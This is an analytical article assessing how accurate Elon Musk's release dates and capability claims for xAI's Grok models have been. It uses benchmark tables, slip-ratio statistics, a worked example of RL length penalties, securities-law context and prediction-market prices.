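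On 25 May Musk said the new model would be out in two to three weeks. IANS also reported that his updates had pointed to a public release in mid-June. When he wrote about the model on 28 June, it had only just reached staff at SpaceX and Tesla. His last forecast was right, but he made it only the day before the release, when he said "tomorrow". CNA reported that customers in the European Union had to wait longer, and that xAI promised them access in mid-July.

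Musk said Grok 4.6 would come out "around August 7". tbreak warned its readers that in "Musk time" this could as easily mean August 14. The model came out on August 12, five days after the date Musk gave, which is a small miss and might not count as one if "around" is read loosely.

Musk gave more release dates for Grok 4.7 than for Grok 4.5, 4.6 or 4.8. The first was 21 August, according to 0dev, a weak source and the only one for that date, but LNT also reported that Musk planned to release the model a few weeks after Grok 4.6. Axios reported that in the week Grok 4.6 came out, he said its successor should arrive in three to four weeks. On 2 September he said it would arrive in ten days, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. On 12 September, the day it was due, he postponed it by a few days, counted here as four.

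Musk's forecast errors for Grok 4.7 shrank from 31 days to 5 as the release approached. They did not shrink relative to how far ahead he was forecasting, since even when he promised the model in a few more days, it took nine.

### Was Grok 4.5 "Opus-class"?

On 28 June Musk wrote that early tests of Grok 4.5 showed "performance close to, perhaps exceeding Opus". At the launch he called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". He didn't give a version number either time, and the comparison means little without one because Anthropic releases a new model in its Claude Opus family every few months.

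Musk did name a version in another post, quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Is Closing In On Anthropic's AI Capabilities*. He wrote that xAI had internally assessed Grok 4.5 as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.7". The company's launch chart compared Grok 4.5 with the newer Opus 4.8 and showed Grok ahead on several tests, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

The evidence against Opus 4.8 is mixed but close:

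| Test | Grok 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 54 | 56 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work) | 1543 | 1600 | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 83.3% | 78.9% | xAI |

The independent scores come from Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) and *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). xAI's figures come from Webtekno's *SpaceXAI, Bugüne Kadarki En Gelişmiş Modeli Grok 4.5'i Tanıttı*. GDPval-AA uses the same Elo scale as Chatbot Arena, on which a model with a 57-point lead wins about 58% of direct comparisons.

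That is a clear but modest lead for Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis also found Grok 4.5 level with or ahead of Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench, which supports xAI's result. Because Grok 4.5 came this close to Opus 4.8, the "Opus-class" claim held, and "roughly comparable" to the older Opus 4.7 is very plausible.

The claims about tokens and cost held too, and more easily. Grok 4.5 wrote about 14,000 tokens per task on the index, over 60% fewer than Opus 4.8, which must therefore have written at least 35,000. At the list prices of $6 and $25 per million output tokens, the output for one task cost:

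Grok 4.5: 14,000 × $6 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.08

Opus 4.8: at least 35,000 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.88

These sums exclude the cost of the text that the models read. On a separate set of coding tasks, Artificial Analysis measured a total cost of about $2.49 per task for Grok 4.5 and $11.80 for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top model at the time, which scored only slightly higher.

Grok 4.5 had become more willing to guess, however. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it answered 52% of questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. Its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%. That rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, and gives the share on which it produced a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. As a share of all questions, the wrong answers went up from

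65% × 25% ≈ 16%

to

48% × 54% ≈ 26%

The new model answered more questions correctly but also gave wrong answers more often, which Artificial Analysis noted is common when models get bigger. The increase in wrong answers is relevant to Musk's description of Grok 4.5 as "maximally truth-seeking", which Axios quoted.

Addy Osmani, a software engineer, wrote that Grok 4.5 failed a few times on scrambled Rubik's cubes when he tried it, but he warned against reading much into a single puzzle. He thought it was fair of another user to call the model "not the best at anything, and not the cheapest either". He described it as a strong all-rounder that competed on speed and value.

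The "Opus-class" claim was also soon out of date. Anthropic had already placed Fable 5 above the Opus family before Grok 4.5 came out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 59 on the index, and the Chinese model Kimi K3, with 57, both passed Grok 4.5 within eight days of its release. By 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Anthropic's new Opus 5 at the top of the index with 63. Grok 4.5 had risen to 56 that month, probably because Artificial Analysis had improved its automatic graders, which raised scores slightly. Musk's claim was right about the Opus models on sale in early July, but a month later Grok 4.5 was about seven points behind the newest Opus.

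### Grok 4.6 gets close to the top

Musk seems to have said less in advance about Grok 4.6 than about the models just before and after it, and it compared better with its rivals than either of those did. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it scored 61 on the index at its release, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62. On GDPval-AA, only Opus 5 was clearly ahead. In a simulation of a bank's customer service desk, Grok 4.6 completed 50.7% of the tasks, just under the best score of 51.3%.

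Grok 4.6 was also efficient on long tasks. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of extended office work, it finished a task in about 53 steps, while Opus 5 took about 103 and read four times as much text. Opus 5 did the work better, though.

xAI kept the price per token unchanged, but the average cost of a task on the index went up from $0.31 with Grok 4.5 to $0.84. Artificial Analysis had changed one of the tests in the meantime, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, most of that increase probably comes from a model that works for longer on each task. A customer who looked only at the price list would have missed it.

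xAI achieved the five-point gain without a new base, by training V9 further and improving the later stages. Grok 4.7, which had a new and larger base, gained only two points over Grok 4.6, though on a harder version of the index where points may be more difficult to gain. The monthly forecast's promise of models "trained from scratch" was therefore not very useful to people using Grok, since the August release didn't meet it and was arguably the best of the three.

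Grok 4.6 didn't stay near the top for long. It scores 31 on the current version of the index, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* gives the median for comparable models as 41. Its score dropped from 61 because the tests became harder, but it fell below the median because of newer rivals, and perhaps also because of weaknesses that the old tests did not reveal.

### Why Grok 4.7 needed nine more days

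On 12 September, when Grok 4.7 was due, Musk announced a delay. He said xAI had perhaps set the penalty on long answers too high during reinforcement learning, so that the model gave up too early on hard problems, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026). IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reported that he also said the model did not check its own work rigorously.

A length penalty is sensible because every token costs money and takes time, and a model rewarded only for correct answers tends to write more and more. So engineers subtract a little from the reward for each token, but it's hard to choose how much.

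Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1. On a certain hard problem, the model can work for 40,000 tokens and be right 40% of the time, or make a quick guess in 2,000 tokens and be right 5% of the time. With a penalty of 0.005 per 1,000 tokens, the average rewards are:

long attempt: 0.40 − 40 × 0.005 = 0.20

quick guess: 0.05 − 2 × 0.005 = 0.04

The long attempt earns more, so training strengthens it. Now double the penalty to 0.01:

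long attempt: 0.40 − 40 × 0.01 = 0

quick guess: 0.05 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.03

The quick guess now earns more, and after enough training the model gives up on problems it could have solved nearly half the time. These numbers are invented, but any penalty above a certain size has this effect.

The same thing happens to checking. If going over the work takes 10,000 tokens and makes a correct answer 8 percentage points more likely, the check raises the average score under the light penalty, which deducts 0.05, but lowers it under the heavy one, which deducts 0.10. The penalties have little effect on easy questions. A model that is right 95% of the time after 3,000 tokens still averages 0.92 under the heavy penalty. That may be why xAI noticed the problem so late, since a model like this would look fine on most everyday requests.

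xAI seems to have fixed it. SpaceXAI's launch post says that Grok 4.7 "works longer on difficult tasks" and checks its work more carefully, which are the two faults Musk had described. The fix had a price. TecnoAndroid's *Grok 4.7 debutta* (2026) reported that the model used about 81,000 output tokens per task on the index, against 36,000 for Grok 4.6 and 27,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At $6 per million tokens, that is about 49 cents of output per task, up from 22 cents.

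Before the delay, Musk had said Grok 4.7 would be more token-efficient than Grok 4.6, according to The Standard. On these figures that forecast was wrong by a wide margin, although part of the difference comes from running Grok 4.7 at a higher effort setting. The nine-day delay was probably the right decision, because meeting Musk's date would have meant releasing a model that gave up on hard problems.

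### Did Grok 4.7 surpass all existing models?

In August, Musk told people to expect "something special" from Grok 4.7 and predicted that after extra training on SpaceX's data it would "exceed all current models", Axios reported. The Standard reported a similar reply he made to Cognition, a maker of AI coding tools, which had written that Grok 4.6 was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly behind Opus 5 and Fable 5. Musk said Grok 4.7 would surpass every existing model. He said Anthropic might soon release something better, but that he would be surprised if any model beat Grok 4.7 at real-world engineering.

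xAI's own results are enough to settle the main claim:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (programming) | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA Briefcase v1.1 (long office tasks) | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long computer tasks) | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
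| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 came first by a large margin on two of the seven tests, electrical engineering and legal work. Fable 5.1 came first on four and was nearly 20 points ahead on Terminal-Bench.

The table also leaves out two of the most important rivals, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which appear only in other charts in the post. Opus 5 is in a chart of programming scores against cost, and GPT-6 Astra is in three charts of office and engineering work. Leaving them out did not always make Grok look better. On GDPval, Grok 4.7 scores 1695 in xAI's chart and GPT-6 Astra scores 1542, which corresponds to Grok winning about 71% of comparisons. But the table doesn't show how Grok compares with either model at computer tasks or medicine. Google's and Meta's models are missing too.

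On the independent index, however, Grok 4.7 scored 46, TecnoAndroid reported, behind Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already on sale in August when Musk made his claim about "all current models", and all three were still ahead of Grok 4.7 at its launch. The claim was therefore wrong even if models released after August are excluded.

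Grok 4.7 did worse against its rivals than Grok 4.6, which had been level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind two other models. TecnoAndroid noted that Grok 4.7 finished below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, though Epoch AI considers that benchmark flawed.

Musk's narrower claim about engineering partly held. Grok 4.7 was clearly the best of the models in xAI's table at electrical engineering. In programming, it came second on both tests, 1.7 points behind the leader on one and 5.5 on the other. Whether the claim held also depends on what "real-world" means. When Grok 4.5 came out, Musk wrote that xAI cared about "real-world usefulness, not benchmarks", and that what mattered was whether engineers at Tesla and SpaceX found the model useful. That's a good aim for a company, but outsiders can't check whether xAI has met it, and the engineers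 judging the model work for Musk.

The launch post made much more modest claims than Musk had. It called Grok 4.7 "highly competitive in its class" and stressed speed and price. Output cost $6 per million tokens for Grok and $50 for Fable 5.1, so a customer could easily prefer Grok without thinking it was the better model.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the next day. IBTimes UK reported that, by Anthropic's own figures, it scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 28 points above Grok 4.7. Musk had been right that Anthropic might soon have something better. By then he had already shifted his hopes to Grok 4.9, which he described as equal to Fable-class models. TecnoAndroid doubted that xAI would ever catch up if it needed two more versions just to match its rivals' existing models.

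### Grok 4.8 and an unfavourable forecast

Musk's first dated forecast for Grok 4.8 came on 14 September, when he wrote that the model would have 2.5 trillion parameters and would finish training and start RL that week, IT之家 reported. Eight weeks later, on 10 November, he announced in a post quoted by The News International that pretraining was done and that the model was now in RL, where "the evals are starting to climb".

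Musk did not say when pretraining had ended, so that part of the forecast may have been right. The part about RL is more doubtful, because scores would normally have started to rise well before November if RL had begun in mid-September. The new software and the cleaning of the fine-tuning data probably delayed it. Musk gave no release date in the September statement, so it doesn't count in the record.

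Musk promised a "soft rollout to Bot users later this week", which means by 15 November. According to Schock, one or two weeks of polishing would follow, and that period has now passed. If this schedule implied a general release by about 29 November, Grok 4.8 was a week late on 6 December. On 29 November, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) still listed the model as in reported beta testing, with no benchmark results or release date.

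It isn't clear which model xAI will release, because several versions seem to be in testing under the name Grok 4.8. In early October, Musk said that most requests to Grok Bot are simple and that an especially fast version of 4.8 would answer them. If xAI releases only that version first, it might meet the date but disappoint people waiting for the full model.

On 10 November, before Grok 4.8 launched, a user asked Musk how it compared with Claude Opus 5.5. He answered, "Not as good," and said that Grok 5 should overtake Opus 5.5 within months. Company owners rarely say this about a product they are about to launch, and the previous version of Grok was supposed to beat every other model.

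Musk's admission is worth taking seriously because he had seen test results and had little to gain from understating them. He may have wanted to lower expectations before the launch or turn attention to Grok 5, but a simpler explanation is that the scores were too far behind for him to claim otherwise. The forecast can't be checked yet because no independent tester has published results for Grok 4.8. It is also an easy forecast to get right, since Grok 4.7 trailed Opus 5.5 by a wide margin on Terminal-Bench.

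Musk said in his announcement that Grok 4.8 was not yet incredible, but that its foundations were well built this time and he expected it to become something special, according to the French translation in Tesla Mag's *Grok 4.8 arrive cette semaine, annonce Elon Musk* (2026). He had said much the same of Grok 3 and Grok 4.7. Nobody can test whether a model is "something special", and he has now used the phrase for one model that came close to leading the field and another that did not.

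TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models released by Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November, and none by xAI. Even if Grok 4.8 would have been respectable in September, it will now have to compete with those eight.

The latest rumour, based on the pale "9" in the teaser image, is that Grok 4.8 will be released on 9 December. xAI has not confirmed this. If the rumour is right, the model will miss the November timetable by about ten days, and xAI will have released a model trained from scratch in three of six months.

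## What the cases have in common and how much weight his next forecast deserves

By 6 December 2026, 23 of the deadlines Musk had set for Grok models had passed, and xAI had met four of them.

| Model | Forecast made | Target | Release | Slip in days | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | about 1 July 2024 | 31 August 2024 | 20 August 2024 | −11 | 0.82 |
| Grok 3 | 1 July 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 48 | 1.26 |
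| Grok 3 | 22 July 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 48 | 1.30 |
| Grok 3 | 13 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 17 February 2025 | −10 | 0.29 |
| Grok 3.5 | 29 April 2025 | 11 May 2025 | 9 July 2025, as Grok 4 | 59 | 5.92 |
| Grok 3.5 | 11 May 2025 | 25 May 2025 | 9 July 2025, as Grok 4 | 45 | 4.21 |
| Grok 4 | 27 June 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 9 July 2025 | −2 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.20 | autumn 2025 | 25 December 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 54 | about 2.4 |
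| Grok 4.20 | 7 December 2025 | 4 January 2026 | 17 February 2026 | 44 | 2.57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 December 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 48 | 3.29 |
| Grok 5 | 7 August 2025 | 31 December 2025 | not out | 340+ | 3.33+ |
| Grok 5 | 14 November 2025 | 31 March 2026 | not out | 250+ | 2.82+ |
| Grok 5 | about 10 December 2025 | about 10 April 2026 | not out | 240+ | 2.98+ |
| Grok 4.4 | about 17 April 2026 | about 10 May 2026 | never | – | – |
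| Grok 4.5 | about 17 April 2026 | about 31 May 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 38 | about 1.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 25 May 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 23 | 2.10 |
| Grok 4.5 | 7 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.6 | late July 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 5 | about 1.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | late July 2026 | 21 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 31 | about 2.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | about 12 August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 12 | 1.43 |
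| Grok 4.7 | 2 September 2026 | 12 September 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 9 | 1.90 |
| Grok 4.7 | 12 September 2026 | 16 September 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Grok 4.8 | mid-November 2026 | about 29 November 2026 | not out | 7+ | about 1.5+ |

A plus sign marks a model that had not been released by 6 December, so both of its numbers are still rising. The table leaves out Musk's plan for a new model every month and his promises about weights, features and Grokipedia. Four of those promises had a single clear deadline, and xAI met two. Including them would bring the total to six deadlines met out of 27.

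Musk met 17% of these forecasts. The median slip was 38 days and the median slip ratio was 2.1, so the typical wait was about twice as long as he had forecast. These medians treat Grok 4.4, which xAI never released, as later than all the others. Some of the forecast dates are approximate, but this hardly affects the medians. For example, *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026) reported the Grok 4.6 forecast on 28 July. If Musk made it that day, the model's slip ratio would be 1.5 instead of about 1.4, and the medians would stay the same.

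Several rows concern the same model. If we count only the first target for each model and treat Grok 4 as a renamed Grok 3.5, there are ten models, and only Grok 2 was on time. Their median slip is 43 days and their median ratio is 2.0. The median ratio for the 13 later forecasts is 2.1, even though Musk knew more about the model when he made them. Missing a date doesn't seem to have made him more cautious about the next one.

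### Days, weeks and months

| Time from forecast to target | Forecasts | Met | Median slip in days | Median slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two weeks or less | 9 | 3 | 5 | about 1.5 |
| between two weeks and two months | 8 | 0 | 41 | about 2.3 |
| two months or more | 6 | 1 | 144 | about 2.1 |

Musk's shortest-range forecasts are his most accurate, but two-thirds of them still failed. Of the three that came true, he made two within four days of the release, when xAI probably had the launch planned. The median slip of 144 days in the last row isn't close to the delay for any of the six forecasts, because Grok 2 and Grok 3 were at most 48 days late and Grok 5 is at least 240 days late.

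The middle row is the most useful, and none of its eight forecasts came true. These forecasts sound well informed because staff are usually already testing a model when Musk says it is three or four weeks away. But xAI is often still finding faults at that stage, such as the length penalty that delayed Grok 4.7, and it can't schedule repairs for faults it hasn't found.

These 23 forecasts aren't enough to tell whether Musk's hedges mean anything. Only one is strongly hedged, his remark that Grok 4.20 "might be ready by Christmas", and it missed by ten days more than the unhedged forecast that followed it.

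Musk has said how he wants people to read his dates. Greenberg and M., in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, quote a 2024 post in which he wrote that he generally aims for the date with a 50% chance, so that half his predictions will be late and half early. If that were true of Grok, each of the ten first targets would be like a coin toss. The chance of one hit or none would be:

(1 + 10) ÷ 2¹⁰ = 11 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 1%

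The ten models aren't independent, because trouble with one can delay the next, so the real chance is somewhat higher. But it's still hard to believe that a Grok model has a 50% chance of being released by the date Musk gives.

### Claims about ability

Claims about what Grok can do are harder to count, because Musk often repeats a claim in a stronger or weaker form. These are the main ones with a verdict:

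| Type of claim | Held | Partly held | Failed | Cannot be tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement on the last Grok | Grok 3 "a big leap forward" | – | Grok 4.20 ten times smarter than Grok 4; Grok 4.7 more token-efficient | – |
| Rank against rivals | Grok 4.5 "Opus-class" | Grok 3 the most powerful AI; Grok 4 the smartest; Grok 4.7 the best at engineering | Grok 3 ahead "by every metric"; Grok 4.7 above all current models | – |
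| Comparison with people | – | Grok 4 smarter than almost all graduate students | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025; AI able to do anything a human can by October 2026 | Grok 4's perfect SAT scores |
| Future achievement | – | Grok making a game's art and code | – | watchable AI television in 2025; Grok 3.5's answers about rocket engines |

Two of the 13 testable claims were right, five were partly right and six were wrong. Four of the six claims about rivals were at least partly right, a slightly better record than for the rest. Most of the achievements Musk forecast, including films, games and new technologies, are not due until the end of the month or later.

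Readers can learn a good deal from how a forecast is worded. Three of the six failed claims were sweeping, covering "every metric", all current models and anything a human can do. The one claim about rivals that held outright compared Grok with only one family of models, and Musk made it after xAI had early test results for Grok 4.5.

Musk's claims about Grok 4.7 became more modest as its release approached. In August he said it would exceed all current models. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* reports that about a week before the release, he said it should be on par with Claude Opus 5.0 but not with Opus 5.1. After the release he pointed to a ranking that put xAI third in agentic coding, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The independent index still had Opus 5 ahead of Grok 4.7, so his later forecast was a little generous, but it was far more accurate than the one in August. His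 forecasts of how Grok will compare with its rivals therefore deserve much more weight in the last week before a release than a month or two earlier.

On 24 September Musk wrote that he was "cautiously optimistic" that SpaceX would have a "Fable/GPT-6 level model in 2 to 3 months", that is, by 24 December. He added that the company could take the lead in about six months if its pace of improvement held. Grok 4.8 is unlikely to fulfil the first forecast. Musk has said it is not as good as Opus 5.5, and IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 comparable to Fable 5.1 on most work.

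### How far the numbers can be trusted

Twenty-three forecasts are a small sample. Even if they were independent, four hits would be compatible with a long-run success rate from about 7% to 37%. They are also closely linked, since all three Grok 5 misses came from one difficult project and four other misses were about Grok 4.7.

The record may also be unfair to Musk, because a missed deadline makes a better news story than a kept one. Greenberg and M. raise this problem about their own list and think it is worse for his recent forecasts, because mainstream journalists have become more hostile to him. For Grok, the accurate forecasts most likely to be missing are announcements that a model would be out tomorrow or later in the week. Adding ten of these would raise the share met from 17% to 42%, but wouldn't change the record for forecasts of several weeks or months. The record can hardly be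 missing many accurate forecasts of that length, because xAI has released only about a dozen main models.

### Delays at other AI companies

Rivals' models run late too. Anthropic said in June 2024 that Claude 3.5 Opus would come out later that year, but never released it. The company reportedly finished training the model but decided releasing it didn't make economic sense.

Meta reportedly delayed Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, to June 2025 and then to "fall or later", after engineers struggled to improve it enough (Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). Press reports in early 2025 said the Chinese company DeepSeek wanted to release its R2 reasoning model by May. DeepSeek missed that date, reportedly in part because of trouble training on Huawei's chips, and went on to other models.

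The Behemoth and R2 cases don't give a slip ratio comparable to Musk's, because Meta never publicly committed to a date for Behemoth and DeepSeek did not announce one for R2. The reported dates came from leaked internal plans. Most AI companies say nothing until a model is nearly ready, so the public never learns how late it is.

OpenAI's Sam Altman is one of the few executives who can be scored in the same way. On 4 April 2025 he wrote that GPT-5 would come out "in a few months". With "a few" read as four, as in Musk's December 2025 forecast for Grok 5, the target was 4 August:

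slip ratio = 125 ÷ 122 ≈ 1.02

GPT-5 was three days late by that measure. It was probably much later than OpenAI had privately planned, but Altman did not name a release period until he could roughly keep to it. In July 2025, he postponed an open-weight model days before its planned release to allow more safety tests. He said he did not know how long they would take, whereas Musk usually announced a new date when a model was delayed. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

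Delays are normal for leading AI models, and Grok's may not be much worse than other companies'. Musk is unusual in announcing so many dates so early.

### Self-driving cars and rockets

Musk's forecasts for his other companies give a larger sample. Greenberg and M. found 43 of his predictions, on any subject, whose deadlines had passed. Hudson Labs (2026), which makes software for financial research, listed 151 of his predictions about Tesla. *NYT Analysis*, by Grind, Ewing and colleagues for The New York Times, covers his public goals for all his companies. NDTV reported that the newspaper reviewed over 69,000 posts and comments from 15 years and found 602 business goals.

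| List | Due and possible to judge | Met on time |
|---|---|---|
| Grok releases | 23 | 17% |
| Greenberg and M., all subjects | 43 | 16% |
| Hudson Labs, Tesla forecasts from February 2019 to January 2022 | 44 | 18% |
| Grind and colleagues, all companies | about 325 | about 35% |

Grind and colleagues' own figure is 19%, but that is a share of all 602 goals. A third of the goals were too vague to check or had no public update, and 13% were not yet due. Leaving both groups out gives:

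19% ÷ (19% + 35%) ≈ 35%

That is about twice as high as in the other lists, perhaps because it includes more ordinary business goals. Greenberg and M. excluded anything Musk could make happen just by deciding to. Applying their rule to Grok would probably remove the forecasts he made one day and four days before a release, leaving two hits in 21.

In that part of Hudson Labs' list, 16 Tesla launches, factory openings and events did take place, and their median slip ratio is about 1.5. That is better than Grok's 2.1, but it leaves out everything that never happened. Shorter forecasts were again sometimes further off in proportion to their length. In April 2020 Musk promised a monthly subscription to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software by the end of that year, and it took 1.8 times as long as he had said. In January 2021 he said the subscription would arrive in one or two months, and it took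 2.9 times as long.

Musk's forecasts were least accurate on self-driving. Of the 11 forecasts about autonomy and robotaxis in the same part of the list, only his promise to release a limited test version of the software in eight days came true on time. He also said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The first paid rides began in Austin in June 2025, with about ten cars and a safety monitor in the front seat.

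"Sometimes I'm not on time," Musk said in 2019, according to SouthGATV's *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?*, "But I get it done". This is his usual defence, and it is a fair point about his companies, since Tesla now runs cars without safety monitors in several cities in Texas and Florida. But it doesn't help anyone who has to plan around a date.

SpaceX's record looks better, at least on a looser test. The Daily Beast reported that of about 150 SpaceX goals in the New York Times analysis, 32% were complete within a year of the target, and 19% were more than a year late or never achieved. Of the goals in those two groups, 63% were complete within a year of the target. By the same standard, nine of the ten Grok models could pass, including Grok 5, which is not yet a year late. But a one-year allowance is much more lenient for a language model than for a rocket.

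Musk's success rate has fallen over time. NDTV reported that he met nearly three-quarters of the goals he announced in 2015, but under half of those from 2020. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and charts, noted from the same figures that he had made more and more promises while the number he fulfilled each year hardly changed. His Grok forecasts all come from the later period, when he was making more promises.

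### Why the dates are too early

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy in 1979. People predict how long a project will take by imagining its steps, and neglect how long similar projects took in the past. In a well-known 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, psychology students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average and took about 55:

slip ratio = 55.5 ÷ 33.9 ≈ 1.6

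Only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had predicted. They had no shareholders to persuade, so ordinary optimism can produce errors nearly as large as Musk's. At Tesla's annual meeting in June 2018, Musk told shareholders that he was naturally optimistic and had a problem with time. In the Model 3's first quarter on the market, Tesla had built 84% fewer of the cars than he predicted (Wieczner, 2018, *Elon Musk Admits Mistakes Caused Tesla's Model 3 Production Delays*).

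The usual way to make forecasts more accurate is to start from past results. Musk has had plenty of results to draw on since 2018, so either he doesn't use them or accuracy is not his main aim.

His forecasts could also be meant to make people work faster. In *'We need to get to Mars before I die.'*, an extract from his biography of Musk, Isaacson describes a July 2021 meeting where Musk told about a hundred workers to stack the Starship rocket on its launchpad. Musk hoped to create "a maniacal sense of urgency". The rocket was not ready to fly until 21 months later.

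The method has sometimes worked. After SpaceX's third failed launch in 2008, Musk gave his team barely six weeks to prepare another rocket, though the previous two had taken about 12 and 17 months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Goal Timelines Tend To Miss The Mark* quotes the launch director, Tim Buzza, as saying, "Sometimes his insane deadlines make sense." SpaceX launched eight weeks after the failure and reached orbit. The team took about a third longer than Musk had allowed, but it was several times faster than before.

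Tom Mueller, who designed SpaceX's early engines, said people make an extra effort if they think they might meet an aggressive schedule, but a physically impossible one demoralises them. He called this "Elon's biggest weakness", in a passage of the biography reproduced in the online notes *Elon Musk*. A manager can set a deadline in a private meeting, but announcing it publicly adds pressure. Universe Magazine's *Chronicles of space promises* argues that Musk learned to use his predictions to put pressure on SpaceX's partners as well as its staff.

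Money is the other likely motive. Investors value Musk's companies largely for what they may do in future, so forecasting an early date can add a lot to their value. Fortune (2026) credited his "lofty vision" with part of the recovery in Tesla's share price, which roughly doubled between March 2025 and a record in December. An opinion piece in the Catalan newspaper Ara made the same argument about the $1.8 trillion valuation he wanted for SpaceX.

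The evidence for this motive in Grok's case is mostly circumstantial. Musk gave two of his five dates for Grok 5 to investors, at Ron Baron's conference and on SpaceX's earnings call. But he gave most of his Grok forecasts on X, often in replies to users, and many were about updates too small to affect a company's value. Investors also didn't react much to his September forecast of a model as good as Fable or GPT-6. Asianet Newsable reported that SpaceX's shares rose 0.2% overnight, after falling 0.2% that day.

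All three explanations predict early dates, so the dates alone can't show which is right. Comparing Musk's public dates with xAI's internal schedules would help. If the internal dates were just as early, he would be fooling himself or pushing his staff, and if they were much later, he would be misleading the public. The little evidence available suggests that he is as optimistic in private, since he told xAI's staff in December 2025 that the company might reach AGI in 2026. The best guess is that real optimism makes the dates early, and that he has little reason to correct them because missing them hasn't hurt him much.

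### What the law allows

SpaceX's shares began trading in the summer of 2026, so public shareholders can now sue over a false statement about Grok. Under the main US anti-fraud rule, they must show that the speaker knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" that gives listed companies' forecasts extra protection from investors' lawsuits. It can protect a forecast if the company labels it as one and attaches meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour does not stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, from bringing its own case.

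A court has applied this law to one of Musk's missed targets. Tesla said in 2017 that it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of that year, but it reached that rate only in the summer of 2018. Shareholders sued, arguing that Musk and Tesla knew the production line was far behind. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), a federal appeals court in California upheld the dismissal. The judges held that being "on track" was part of the forecast rather than a separate statement of present fact, and that Tesla had given adequate warnings.

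Statements about the present are riskier. In 2018 Musk falsely wrote that he had secured the funding to buy out Tesla's shareholders at $420 a share. The Daily Beast noted that he and Tesla paid $40 million to settle the SEC's fraud case, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. A jury later found him not liable to shareholders who sued over the statement, even though the judge had already ruled it untrue.

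By this standard, Musk's August remark to investors that Grok 5 "should be out before the end of this year" is fairly safe, because the call opened with the usual warning. A post on X without a warning would normally need the second kind of protection, which requires a shareholder to prove that Musk knew xAI could not meet the date. A long record of missed dates suggests that he should have known, which is not enough. Telling investors that a model is "currently being trained" when it is not would be much riskier. But the law gives Musk little reason to choose later dates.

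### What bettors thought

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 11 cents implies a chance of about 11%. Polymarket's *Grok 5 released by...?* opened on 7 August 2025, the day Musk promised Grok 5 by the end of the year. An open beta counts as a release under its rules, but Grok 4.5 or a similar update does not. Since Grok 5 has not come out, the right outcome for every deadline so far is "no".

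| Grok 5 released by | Market | Date of price | Implied chance | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | Polymarket | late April 2026 | 9% | no | 0.008 |
| 30 June 2026 | Polymarket | 3 June 2026 | 11% | no | 0.012 |
| 30 June 2026 | Kalshi | 3 June 2026 | 14% | no | 0.020 |
| 30 September 2026 | Kalshi | 3 June 2026 | 83% | no | 0.689 |
| 31 December 2026 | Kalshi | 3 June 2026 | 87% | not yet due | – |

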